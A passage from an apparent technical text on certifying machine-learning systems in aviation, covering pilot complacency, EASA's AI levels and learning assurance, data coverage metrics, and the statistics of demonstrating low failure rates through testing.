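These times apply only if somebody is paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who automate a task because people are unreliable often still rely on a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and even motivated observers get worse at it within about half an hour. They also lose skills they don't practise, which they need most when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may need the most investment in operator training.

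Suppose the runway network errs once in 10,000 approaches and a pilot flies 200 approaches a year. The pilot would see one error every 50 years. After a few thousand correct landings, the pilot could reasonably trust the display and would usually be right.

Psychologists call the resulting drop in checking complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simple simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. The effect largely disappeared when watching the automation was their only task, but pilots usually have other tasks. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and reported that simple practice did not overcome it.

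How quickly drivers take over from automated cars also depends on their attention. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, with a mean of 2.7. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task, and less time if they had already been through a takeover in the experiment. In most such studies, the car signals the driver to take over, whereas a network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway gives no sign of a problem.

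Manufacturers can keep people more involved by having them fly by hand regularly, training them on simulated failures, or giving them a task that requires them to look outside. Some cars use cameras to check where the driver is looking. These cameras can detect a driver who is looking at a phone, as the safety driver was before the fatal Tempe crash of 2018, but not one who is watching the road and thinking about something else.

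### When the person and the machine fail together

A safety analyst wants to know how often the person misses the failures that the machine actually makes:

uncaught failures = machine failures × share of them that the person misses

Suppose the network picks the wrong runway once in 10,000 approaches. In clear-weather trials, pilots miss one such error in 100. Multiplying the two gives one uncaught error in a million approaches. But suppose half the network's errors happen in haze, where pilots miss half of them:

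(0.5 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.255

10⁻⁴ × 0.255 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

The network and the pilots together now fail about 25 times as often as the trials suggested, although neither the network nor the pilots in clear weather have become worse.

On the 737 MAX, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also produced alerts that made MCAS harder to identify. Cardosi and colleagues cite a 2021 review which found that safety assessments seem to assume that a failure does not affect how well pilots perform. They consider that assumption unlikely to hold, since stress alone can make performance worse.

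In *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the judgements of people and image classifiers. The combination could beat either alone, even if one was less accurate, as long as their errors were not too closely correlated. Results are often worse when people decide for themselves whether to accept a machine's advice. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

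This is awkward for certification, since automated systems are usually installed because they are better than the pilot. An applicant can't assume that adding a person makes a system safer, although most of the experiments did not involve flying, and a person may still catch some dangerous errors even when average accuracy falls.

### EASA's study of flying with fewer pilots

Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that crew members can rest. Manufacturers have proposed carrying only two pilots and letting one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations.

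In a 2025 study for EASA, researchers used risk analysis and simulator trials to assess whether having a single pilot at the controls during the cruise could be as safe as today's two-pilot operation. They also considered flights with only one pilot on board. They concluded that, with current cockpit designs, an applicant could not sufficiently demonstrate that a single pilot in the cruise would be as safe.

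Their concerns included a lone pilot becoming incapacitated or falling asleep with nobody there to notice, and the loss of the second pilot's cross-checks. A resting pilot would also need time to wake up, get to the cockpit and understand the situation while still groggy. A sleeping pilot can therefore help with problems that develop over many minutes, but not with faster emergencies like those MCAS caused.

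The study did not show that two pilots are always necessary. Better automation could monitor the pilot's health and take over some of the cross-checks. The manufacturer would then have to show that this automation catches the errors the second pilot used to catch, and that the remaining pilot can catch the automation's errors.

### What EASA expects of human oversight

EASA's 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* sorts uses of AI by how much they leave to people. At Level 1, the AI assists a person by presenting information (1A) or supporting a decision (1B). At Level 2, the AI also acts. At 2A, it carries out tasks under the user's direction, and the user keeps full authority. At 2B, it can make and carry out decisions while the user supervises and can override it, so the user has only partial authority. Level 3 covers systems that people supervise only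 when alerted, or not at all.

For Levels 1 and 2, EASA expects the applicant to design the system so that its user can oversee it. The user should get explanations that are relevant, understandable and early enough to use, along with an indication of how reliable an output is. The system should monitor whether it is within its operating domain and alert the user if it is not. It should also be designed to limit user errors and help the user detect and recover from them.

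These requirements are useful, but each can fail in the landing system. If the explanation comes from the network that chose the taxiway, it may highlight the taxiway's long straight edges and make the mistake more convincing. A reliability indicator helps only if it drops when the network is wrong, and learned components can report high confidence when they are wrong. Engineers can make the domain monitor more independent by building it separately from the network, but it will miss errors in ordinary conditions. If it gives many false warnings, pilots will learn to ignore it.

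### Whether to count the monitor as a safeguard

Aviation's record is the first argument for crediting a human monitor in a safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized Boeing's assumptions but called the industry's safety record a direct result of human capabilities. Pilots can deal with failures that nobody listed, and they can use information that the automation lacks, such as a controller's tone of voice or the sight of another aircraft on the runway. If analysts gave pilots no credit, many existing aircraft would fail their safety assessments, and manufacturers might replace the pilot's judgement with more automation that has failures of its own.

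The case against giving a design credit for human monitoring is that an applicant can easily claim the pilot will be vigilant but can hardly test that claim. The credit lowers the requirements for the design, so the applicant has a reason to be optimistic about the pilot. A trial can include only the failures that engineers know about, and for a learned component the unknown ones may be the most dangerous. If the pilot misses a failure, it is easy to blame the pilot and leave the design unchanged.

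Neither argument supports a single rule for all systems. The network that recommends a cruising altitude, described earlier, is a good case for giving credit because a bad recommendation develops slowly and the pilot can check it against other information before acting. At 100 feet with a centred display, the pilot has a few seconds and perhaps a hazy view out of the window. The applicant should get credit for the pilot there only if representative crews have caught that failure without warning and with all its effects present. Even then, a handful of successful crews would not justify assuming that the pilot will always catch it.

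## Assuring the training data and the learned model

A pilot may not notice when the network gives a wrong runway position, so the authority also needs evidence about the network itself. Much of the evidence for ordinary software is a trail linking each line of code to a requirement, which a trained network lacks. EASA replaces this trail with learning assurance, a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished model.

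EASA defines learning assurance as all the "planned and systematic actions" used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The learned component must then perform as required, including on inputs outside its training data. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that it focuses on the learning process because a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and process that produced it.

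Suppose the hypothetical airliner has a landing aid. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each camera image, ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from those corners, and the pilots see the result on a display.

### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from the requirements on the whole aircraft to individual pieces of software and hardware, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA keeps the top of the V and adds a second dip at the bottom for the learned part, which makes a W. In that lower part, the developers of the landing aid:

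1. state what the network must do and in which conditions
2. collect, label and check images
3. train the network
4. verify the trained network
5. convert it to run on the aircraft's computer
6. verify the converted version and integrate it with the rest of the system
7. obtain an independent check of the data and the learning

Developers usually go through these steps more than once. If the network performs poorly at dusk, they may collect more dusk images, retrain it and repeat the later steps.

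EASA applies the steps to what it calls an AI/ML constituent, meaning the model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. In the landing aid, this includes the code that crops each camera image before the network receives it.

### Stating where the network must work

The developers start from requirements on the aircraft and its systems, such as how accurate the displayed position must be. They cannot break these down into pieces that each correspond to a few lines of code, so they describe in detail the conditions in which the network has to meet them. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an explainer on EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that EASA calls this description a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement, but engineers can tell whether an output came from the declared conditions.

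EASA asks for two descriptions of the operating domain. One covers the whole system, including its airports, weather and lighting. The other covers the learned constituent and adds whatever else affects its inputs, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. The learned constituent's ranges may be narrower than the system's. For example, the aircraft might use another sensor to land in fog, while the learned constituent covers only clear air. Its ranges are occasionally wider, because training on slightly worse conditions can improve performance within the system's limits.

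The allowed range of one condition can depend on another. Snow may lie on a runway at −5°C but not at 30°C, so a list of separate limits would include combinations that never occur. The developers also have to identify edge cases, which are rare in one respect (a very low sun), and corner cases, which are rare in several at once (a very low sun over a wet runway with worn paint). Specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning review the result.

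All the later steps depend on this review. If worn paint isn't listed as a condition, nobody will check whether the images include it.

### Collecting and checking the images

EASA asks developers to set requirements for the data. The developers of the landing aid need to know where each image came from, whether anything has corrupted it, and whether it is still current, since an airport may have repainted the runway. They also need accurate labels. If the people who mark the runway corners are often three pixels off, comparing the network's output with their labels cannot show that it is accurate to two pixels.

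Routine data preparation can introduce errors. EASA mentions flipping images as one way to enlarge a data set, but flipping an image of two parallel runways puts the left runway on the right. Developers also sometimes remove outliers. An image washed out by glare may look like one, and deleting it would hide a condition in which the network is likely to fail.

The developers then divide the images into three sets. They fit the network's weights to the training set, use the validation set to compare versions during training, and reserve the test set for verification. A camera takes many nearly identical pictures during one approach, so dividing them at random would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. The developers can avoid this by keeping all the images from an approach, or better still from an airport, in the same set. EASA expects strict independence between the sets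 for more critical uses and may accept some shared data for less critical ones.

Each set should also be complete and representative. A complete set covers the whole operating domain, and a representative one has roughly the mix of conditions the aircraft will meet in service. Suppose 5% of an airline's landings happen at dusk. A set of 10,000 images with none from dusk is incomplete. A set with 5,000 from dusk covers that condition but is not representative, so the average error on it would not predict the average error in service. Developers might still want the extra dusk images for training, because a network may need many examples of a rare condition to handle it well.

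EASA supported a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for checking data, generalisation and robustness. The project found no general test for whether a data set is complete. Developers rarely have reliable information about how often each condition occurs, so they have to assess data sets case by case, using several tools and usually a lot of expert judgement.

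One method that MLEAP examined compresses the data into two or three dimensions and plots them, so that an expert can look for clusters and empty areas. Another measures the similarity between samples in two sets, such as the training and test sets. These methods can reveal an obvious gap, but a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in an image, so it can look evenly filled even when no images include worn paint.

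### Measuring how much of the domain the data cover

EASA also suggests dividing the operating domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. For the landing aid, one box might contain approaches at dusk, in light rain, between two and three kilometres from the runway. In an earlier report, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried this on a domain with only two categories and assessed the result by looking at the distribution.

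Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turned the idea into a numerical criterion:

coverage = relevant boxes with at least one test ÷ all relevant boxes

The developers pass only if coverage is 1. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried this on a collision-avoidance system with five inputs, including the height difference between two aircraft and the time until they are closest. Dividing each input into steps gave 55,296,000 boxes. They then left out the system's previous advice and assumed that the other aircraft was flying level, which reduced the number to 192,000.

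Next they removed boxes that could not lead to a collision. Their aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, and they count a height difference of 100 feet or less as a conflict. With ten seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the aircraft start within about 633 feet of each other:

100 + 3,200 × (10 ÷ 60) ≈ 633

After they also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, 76,416 boxes remained. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but reached only 2,001 of these boxes, or 2.62%. This shows that a very large data set can miss most of a domain, but the score should not be used to judge the system, because the original scenarios were not designed for coverage. The method also lists the empty boxes so that engineers can write new tests for them.

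The largest reduction, from 55 million boxes to 192,000, came from simplifying the problem, which left out encounters where other aircraft climb or descend. These encounters happen in real flight, so a manufacturer would have to put them back. A box also counts as covered after a single test, even if the system gave the wrong advice. Stefani and colleagues therefore describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

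The landing aid would be much harder to cover. Ten conditions with ten steps each would give ten billion boxes, and two images in the same box could still differ in ways that no condition describes. One might show a car park beside the runway and the other a freshly painted taxiway.

Writing the domain can be as difficult as covering it, because experts may not know how conditions such as wind, cloud and visibility combine. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition gives nearby conditions a score, which is 1 at the recorded point and falls toward 0 with distance. The method then combines the scores:

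combined score = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × …

If a new condition scores 0.6 from one recording and 0.5 from another, its combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.8. The condition is inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold, which engineers calibrate on held-out data. If a condition known to be outside the domain scores too high, the method narrows the influence of the recordings that raised its score. Drawing a single boundary around all the data instead could enclose large areas that no flight had recorded.

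But a domain built this way reflects only the recorded conditions. Ten thousand summer landings will not produce a domain that includes snow, even if the airline intends to fly all winter. The method is therefore more useful for comparing the conditions the data support with those the airline wants to fly in, so that the developers can collect images of the missing conditions or rule out flying in them.

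### Training and verifying the model

Before training, the developers choose the network's design, the learning algorithm and the measure of error. They record these choices and keep the data and the model under version control, so that an authority can tell which data produced the model on the aircraft.

The trained network then has to generalise, meaning it must perform adequately on data it was not trained on. Valentin and colleagues trained a network to find runway corners, much like the one in the landing aid. Its mean error was 1.6 pixels on the training images but 4.4 on new ones. The median rose much less, from 1.3 to 1.9 pixels, because a minority of very poor results raised the mean, mostly on images where part of the runway was hidden or out of frame. From several kilometres away, an error of more than two pixels can make the calculated position wrong by hundreds of metres. This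 network therefore looks usable if judged by its median error but not by its mean, so the developers need to justify the measure they choose.

EASA expects applicants to put a limit on the drop in performance, called a generalisation bound. It usually has this form:

probability that (error in the domain − error on the sample) is less than ε ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the network misplaces a corner on 1% of the sample images, with ε at half a percentage point and δ at 1%. The developers could then say with 99% confidence that it will misplace a corner on less than 1.5% of images in service. This holds only if the images in service come from the same mix of conditions as the sample. Valentin and colleagues took their training and test images from the same simulators and satellite pictures, so their results do not show how well the network would work with a real camera. The network could also fail every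 time in a rare condition such as glare and still meet the bound, because the bound applies only to the average.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing in adverse but foreseeable conditions. Stability, a related property, means that a small change in the input does not greatly change the output. To check both, the developers could take images the network handles well, add blur, raindrops or a slight change in brightness, and measure how far the corners move. According to Christensen and colleagues' work on safety nets, EASA wants evidence of this across the whole operating domain, including edge and corner cases, but no finite set of tests can provide it for a very large range of inputs.

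Mathematical proof can sometimes provide the missing assurance. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Those networks take a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write a rule like "if the other aircraft is far away and moving off, give no warning" and check that the network follows it for every possible input. An image, however, consists of many thousands of numbers, and nobody has a formula for which combinations show a runway.

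### Putting the model on the aircraft

Converting the network for the smaller computer on the aircraft can change its outputs. For example, the aircraft's computer might store each corner's horizontal position as one of 256 values. On an image 1,024 pixels wide, these values are four pixels apart, so rounding alone can move a corner by up to two pixels. The developers therefore rerun the test set on the converted network.

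From this point, conventional methods apply more easily. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft industry standard, treats a deployed model as software and its processors and sensors as hardware that fails at random.

Integration connects the network to the real camera, display and position software. This can introduce new errors even if every part works on its own. If an image reaches the network a tenth of a second late, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second has moved seven metres. The developers test the complete constituent against its requirements and then continue up the right side of the W.

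EASA also wants an independent check of the data and the learning. The check is useful at this late stage because the domain and the data may have changed several times since the first plan. As a means of compliance, EASA suggests that the test data cover the whole operating domain with the "necessary" completeness and representativeness. As Stefani and colleagues point out, this suggestion does not specify how to demonstrate the necessary level, so two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same images.

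### Explanations as evidence

Besides the short explanations that pilots need in flight, EASA requires detailed explanations of how a model produces its results, for use by developers, authorities and accident investigators. The detailed explanations could show that a network gets the right answer for a bad reason, which test scores alone may not reveal.

Valentin and colleagues looked for such reasons in their runway network, which divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. They found 512 recurring patterns in these numbers and could closely approximate a patch by combining eight of them. They checked how often each pattern occurred in images from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. They classed patterns that were about equally common in all four sources as content, because these probably had to do with runways, and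 patterns concentrated in one or two sources as style, because these more likely reflected the way those images looked.

The inspected examples supported this division. Content patterns responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while style patterns responded to surface textures and flaws in computer-generated images. Content accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance, which is some evidence that the network had not simply learned the quirks of one simulator.

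However, the percentage is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. The researchers drew the line at the median, so half the patterns would count as content in any network. A second network, which they trained from scratch, scored 80%, statistically indistinguishable from the first, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. If all four sources showed only clear skies, a pattern that depended on clear skies would also count as content. A taxiway also has tarmac edges, so a network could rely entirely on content patterns and still mark the corners of a taxiway.

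The researchers present the analysis as necessary for approval but do not claim it is sufficient. It could help a reviewer reject a network that depends on simulator flaws. To strengthen this evidence, they propose specifying which patterns a network should rely on and checking whether the results stay the same after retraining.

### What EASA will accept

EASA's AI levels depend on how much authority the system has. A Level 1 system advises a person, and a Level 2 system acts under a person's supervision. A Level 3 system has full authority, either with remote monitoring (3A) or with nobody involved (3B). EASA's September 2026 paper also lists a Level 0, for AI that analyses information in the background without interacting with an end user. The landing aid is at Level 1 if it only displays a position, and would be at Level 2 if it also steered the aircraft under the pilots' supervision.

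An AI level differs from an assurance level, which depends on the harm a failure could cause. A display that leaves every decision to the pilots could still cause a crash if it is wrong at 100 feet.

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA limits the assurance levels it will initially accept:

- If the model learned from labelled examples, no item in the learned constituent may be at level A or B.
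- If it learned from unlabelled data, its items may be at level D only.
- Applicants may not lower the level of an item inside a learned constituent.

EASA says it has little operating experience with its guidance, and that nobody has yet established how to meet some of the harder objectives for the most critical uses. Generalisation bounds are a particular problem for unlabelled data. Issue 02 of the guidance does not cover Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning, or models that keep learning in service.

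The ban on lowering levels affects redundant designs. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes split a function between independent items and develop some of them to a lower level than the function requires. Inside a learned constituent at level C, two networks that check each other would both still need level C.

Under these limits, whether EASA would accept the landing aid depends on the assumption about the pilots. Level C is enough if the safety assessment counts on the crew to catch the error, but otherwise the aid needs level A and EASA would not accept it.

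### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA's concept papers are not law, although EASA can apply their contents to an individual project. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and models trained on labelled or unlabelled data, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them.

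In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and systems that reason from explicit knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August.

EASA's announcements of the NPA and of Proposed Issue 03 do not mention lifting the limits on assurance levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a new provision in Proposed Issue 03 under which an EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one if an applicant shows that a system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This could matter a good deal in practice, because a function that needs level B would then need only level C, the highest level that Issue 02 allows.

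The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, also stops at level C. SAE International and EUROCAE had aimed to publish it in June 2026, after an early ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's page for the committee, WG-114, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

The AI Act affects aircraft mostly indirectly, through Article 108, which requires EASA to build the Act's requirements into aviation rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments to the Act give national authorities until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision, and give providers until 2 December 2026 to introduce transparency measures for AI-generated content. Neither deadline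 changes what the maker of a landing aid has to show EASA.

### Does a careful process show that failures are rare?

A network can go through every step of the W and still fail too often. Even if the developers document their data perfectly, cover every box and have an independent team check the work, they haven't shown that the network gives wrong runway positions less than once in 100,000 flight hours, let alone once in a billion. Critics of process evidence could add that extensive documentation may make an unreliable network look well understood.

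Supporters of learning assurance can reply that authorities approve ordinary software on the same basis. Even at level A, DO-178C requires a disciplined process, not a failure rate. It would be inconsistent to reject learned components for lacking a failure rate that authorities have never required for other software.

This reply is fair but incomplete. The process for ordinary software has a long service record, and its traceability helps engineers find behaviour that nobody asked for. They have no equally good way to find it in a network, and EASA acknowledges this by planning for extra safeguards where developers cannot fully open the "black box".

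The two kinds of software also differ in how engineers treat known errors. A programmer who finds that the landing-gear horn sounds at the wrong height can correct the line of code responsible. The developers of the landing aid know that their network misplaces some corners, but retraining it to correct one image may make it worse on others, so at some point they have to decide that the remaining errors are few enough. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. They also say that a deployed model is either correct or incorrect, like other software. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model errs no more often than its requirements allow.

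Unlike conventional software assurance, learning assurance therefore requires someone to measure how often the model fails. The process gives an authority reasons to trust the measured rate by showing where the test images came from and which conditions they cover. Measuring the rate may be practical for a failure allowed once in 100,000 flight hours, the strictest requirement that EASA's current limits would place on the landing aid.

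## Working out how much testing is enough

Suppose the maker of the landing aid wants to show that it gives a wrong runway position on fewer than one approach in 100,000. Engineers can run it on ordinary airline flights while the pilots land without it, then compare its output with the aircraft's recorded track. A short calculation gives the number of approaches they need, provided the network doesn't change during the test.

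### What a test without failures can prove

If failures are independent and have a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in n hours is:

chance of no failures = e^(−rate × n)

A high rate would make a test without failures unlikely. At 95% confidence, engineers reject every rate that would produce such a test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which:

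e^(−rate × n) = 0.05

rate × n = ln 20 ≈ 3

Zero failures in n hours of testing therefore supports a failure rate below about 3/n per hour. The same rule works for approaches, miles or images, as long as each is an independent trial.

Showing that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. The landing aid can fail only during an approach, so it needs 300,000 approaches. A hundred airliners each landing four times a day would complete them in about two years, which is slow but possible.

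The landing aid would have to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. If it were twice as good as required, it would still have a 78% chance of failing the test by having at least one failure in 300,000 approaches. If it were ten times as good, the chance would be 26%. Engineers can instead plan a test that allows one failure, which takes about 474,000 approaches. But if they plan the shorter test and extend it only after seeing a failure, a system right at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

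*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, does the same calculation for self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the company would have to observe 96 deaths.

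Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is close to the RAND distance, but the company drove those miles in commercial service, not in testing beforehand. Its figures count fatal and serious-injury crashes together and imply about three of them.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

For a catastrophic failure condition, which is limited to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the same rule gives three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Even the service life of a whole fleet is too short to test for this rate. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite an estimate that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of a single failure at this rate.

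Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just met this requirement would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

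Butler and Finelli then checked whether any of the usual shortcuts would help. One such shortcut, the reliability growth model, uses the times between failures to predict how reliable a program will be after its programmers fix each bug. They fitted one to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, it predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

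Running tests faster than real time helps if a system seldom has to act. At a tenth of a second per test, testing a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it would still take more than a million years.

Redundant versions do not avoid the problem either, because someone has to show that they fail independently. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see it. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence at these rates but cannot establish it.

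Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian statistics, in which an observer updates a prior belief about the failure rate as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give even odds on another billion. An observer can reach a much stronger conclusion from a short test only by believing most of it beforehand.

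These arguments show the limits of testing alone, not that any particular system is unsafe. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers use the argument to defend the aviation software guidelines, saying the guidelines are right not to ask for a number because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini disagree. They want assessors to state how confident they are that a system meets its limit, even if the answer is embarrassing. Deploying a system on weak evidence would then be an open decision about acceptable risk. Their proposal seems especially reasonable for learned components, because the development process provides weaker evidence for them.

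They also reject the idea, often attributed to them, that there is one fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence engineers can collect. For the landing aid, the lowest failure rate they could demonstrate is probably around 10⁻⁵ per approach, because demonstrating a rate ten times lower would take the same hundred airliners 20 years.

### Measuring an error rate on images

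The developers of the landing aid also want to know how often the network misplaces a runway corner in a single image. They expect some errors here, so they need an estimate rather than a test without failures. Pai uses a standard bound for the number of samples:

samples ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the estimate misses by more than that. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence:

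ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

The bound holds for any true error rate, but only if the network is fixed before testing and the test images are independent samples of the conditions in service. If the developers try 20 networks on the same test images and keep the best, its score will probably overstate its accuracy, because it was selected partly by luck.

Cutting the margin to a tenth of a percentage point takes 100 times as many images, or 1.84 million. As Pai notes, the bound is pessimistic, and methods that make stronger assumptions can require fewer images. If the true error rate is around 10%, the usual normal approximation needs only about 3,500 images for a margin of one percentage point.

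Collecting 18,400 independent images is much harder than just collecting 18,400 images. A camera taking ten images a second produces 1,800 during a three-minute approach. Ten approaches produce 18,000, but these show only ten combinations of runway, weather and light. If the network fails on one image because of a shadow across the runway, it will probably fail on the next one too.

Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that come in groups like this:

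effective sample = images ÷ [1 + (images per approach − 1) × correlation]

If errors within an approach have a correlation of 0.5, the 18,000 images provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. The developers would learn more by taking one image from each of many approaches, at different airports and in different seasons.

### From images to flight hours

The safety assessment needs a failure rate per flight hour, not per image. Pai's warning system for taxiing pilots, described earlier, shows how to convert a per-image rate into an hourly one. His full design confirms a No Entry sign only if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, so the system misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.

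Suppose the network misses the sign in one image out of ten, and that the misses are independent. The chance of missing the sign is the sum of the chances of exactly 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 misses:

chance of k misses = (ways to choose k images from 12) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ

sum for k = 7 to 12 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

This is comfortably below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. With two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours:

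2 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

A system whose network is wrong on a tenth of its images appears fairly reliable only because the first calculation treats misses on the same sign as independent, which they aren't. In the worst case, the network misses a sign in all twelve images or in none. The system then misses one sign in ten, or 0.05 per flight hour, which is 2,000 times the first result.

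Pai recognises this and uses the calculation only to set a requirement for the network. The system would just meet its limit if the network missed 12.4% of images, so he requires a measured miss rate of at most 10%. He sets the margin of error at half the gap between these rates, or 1.2 percentage points, and allows a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it. Testing to this standard requires 26,393 independent images.

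Engineers have to verify the finished system on realistic sequences of images, including the correlations between images. The simplest way is to count signs. By the 3/n rule, they would need 15,000 independent encounters with signs, without a miss, to support the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

### Ways to need less testing

Manufacturers have good reason to look for a cheaper alternative to road testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposals for reducing road tests of automated driving. It finds gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them, and no complete replacement for driving on real roads. It also quotes a draft international standard, which suggests that cars able to drive themselves in some conditions need about as much road testing as today's driver assistance systems. The usual way of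 calculating the test distance would give an unachievable target, so the draft proposes an amount that companies can manage.

Each way of reducing the amount of testing adds an assumption, which the authority then has to judge.

Conservative Bayesian inference adds a prior belief to the test evidence. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. With the conservative method, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

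Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before the test that the landing aid fails on at most one approach in a million. The most pessimistic prior puts that 90% at exactly one in a million. It puts the other 10% just above the limit of one in 100,000, where a test without failures is least able to rule it out. After n approaches without a failure, confidence that the landing aid meets its limit is:

0.9 × e^(−n ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ [0.9 × e^(−n ÷ 1,000,000) + 0.1 × e^(−n ÷ 100,000)]

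This method reaches 95% confidence after about 83,000 approaches instead of 300,000. If the assessor is only 50% sure to begin with, the test needs about 327,000 approaches, so the method doesn't reduce the testing. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, an assessor who is 90% sure of 10⁻¹⁰ would still need 830 million hours of testing.

The saving therefore depends on how well the 90% is justified. An assessor might argue that simple protection software is probably free of faults, but cannot argue this for a network whose developers already know that it makes errors. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to systems that fail during the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent and adds a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous run failed.

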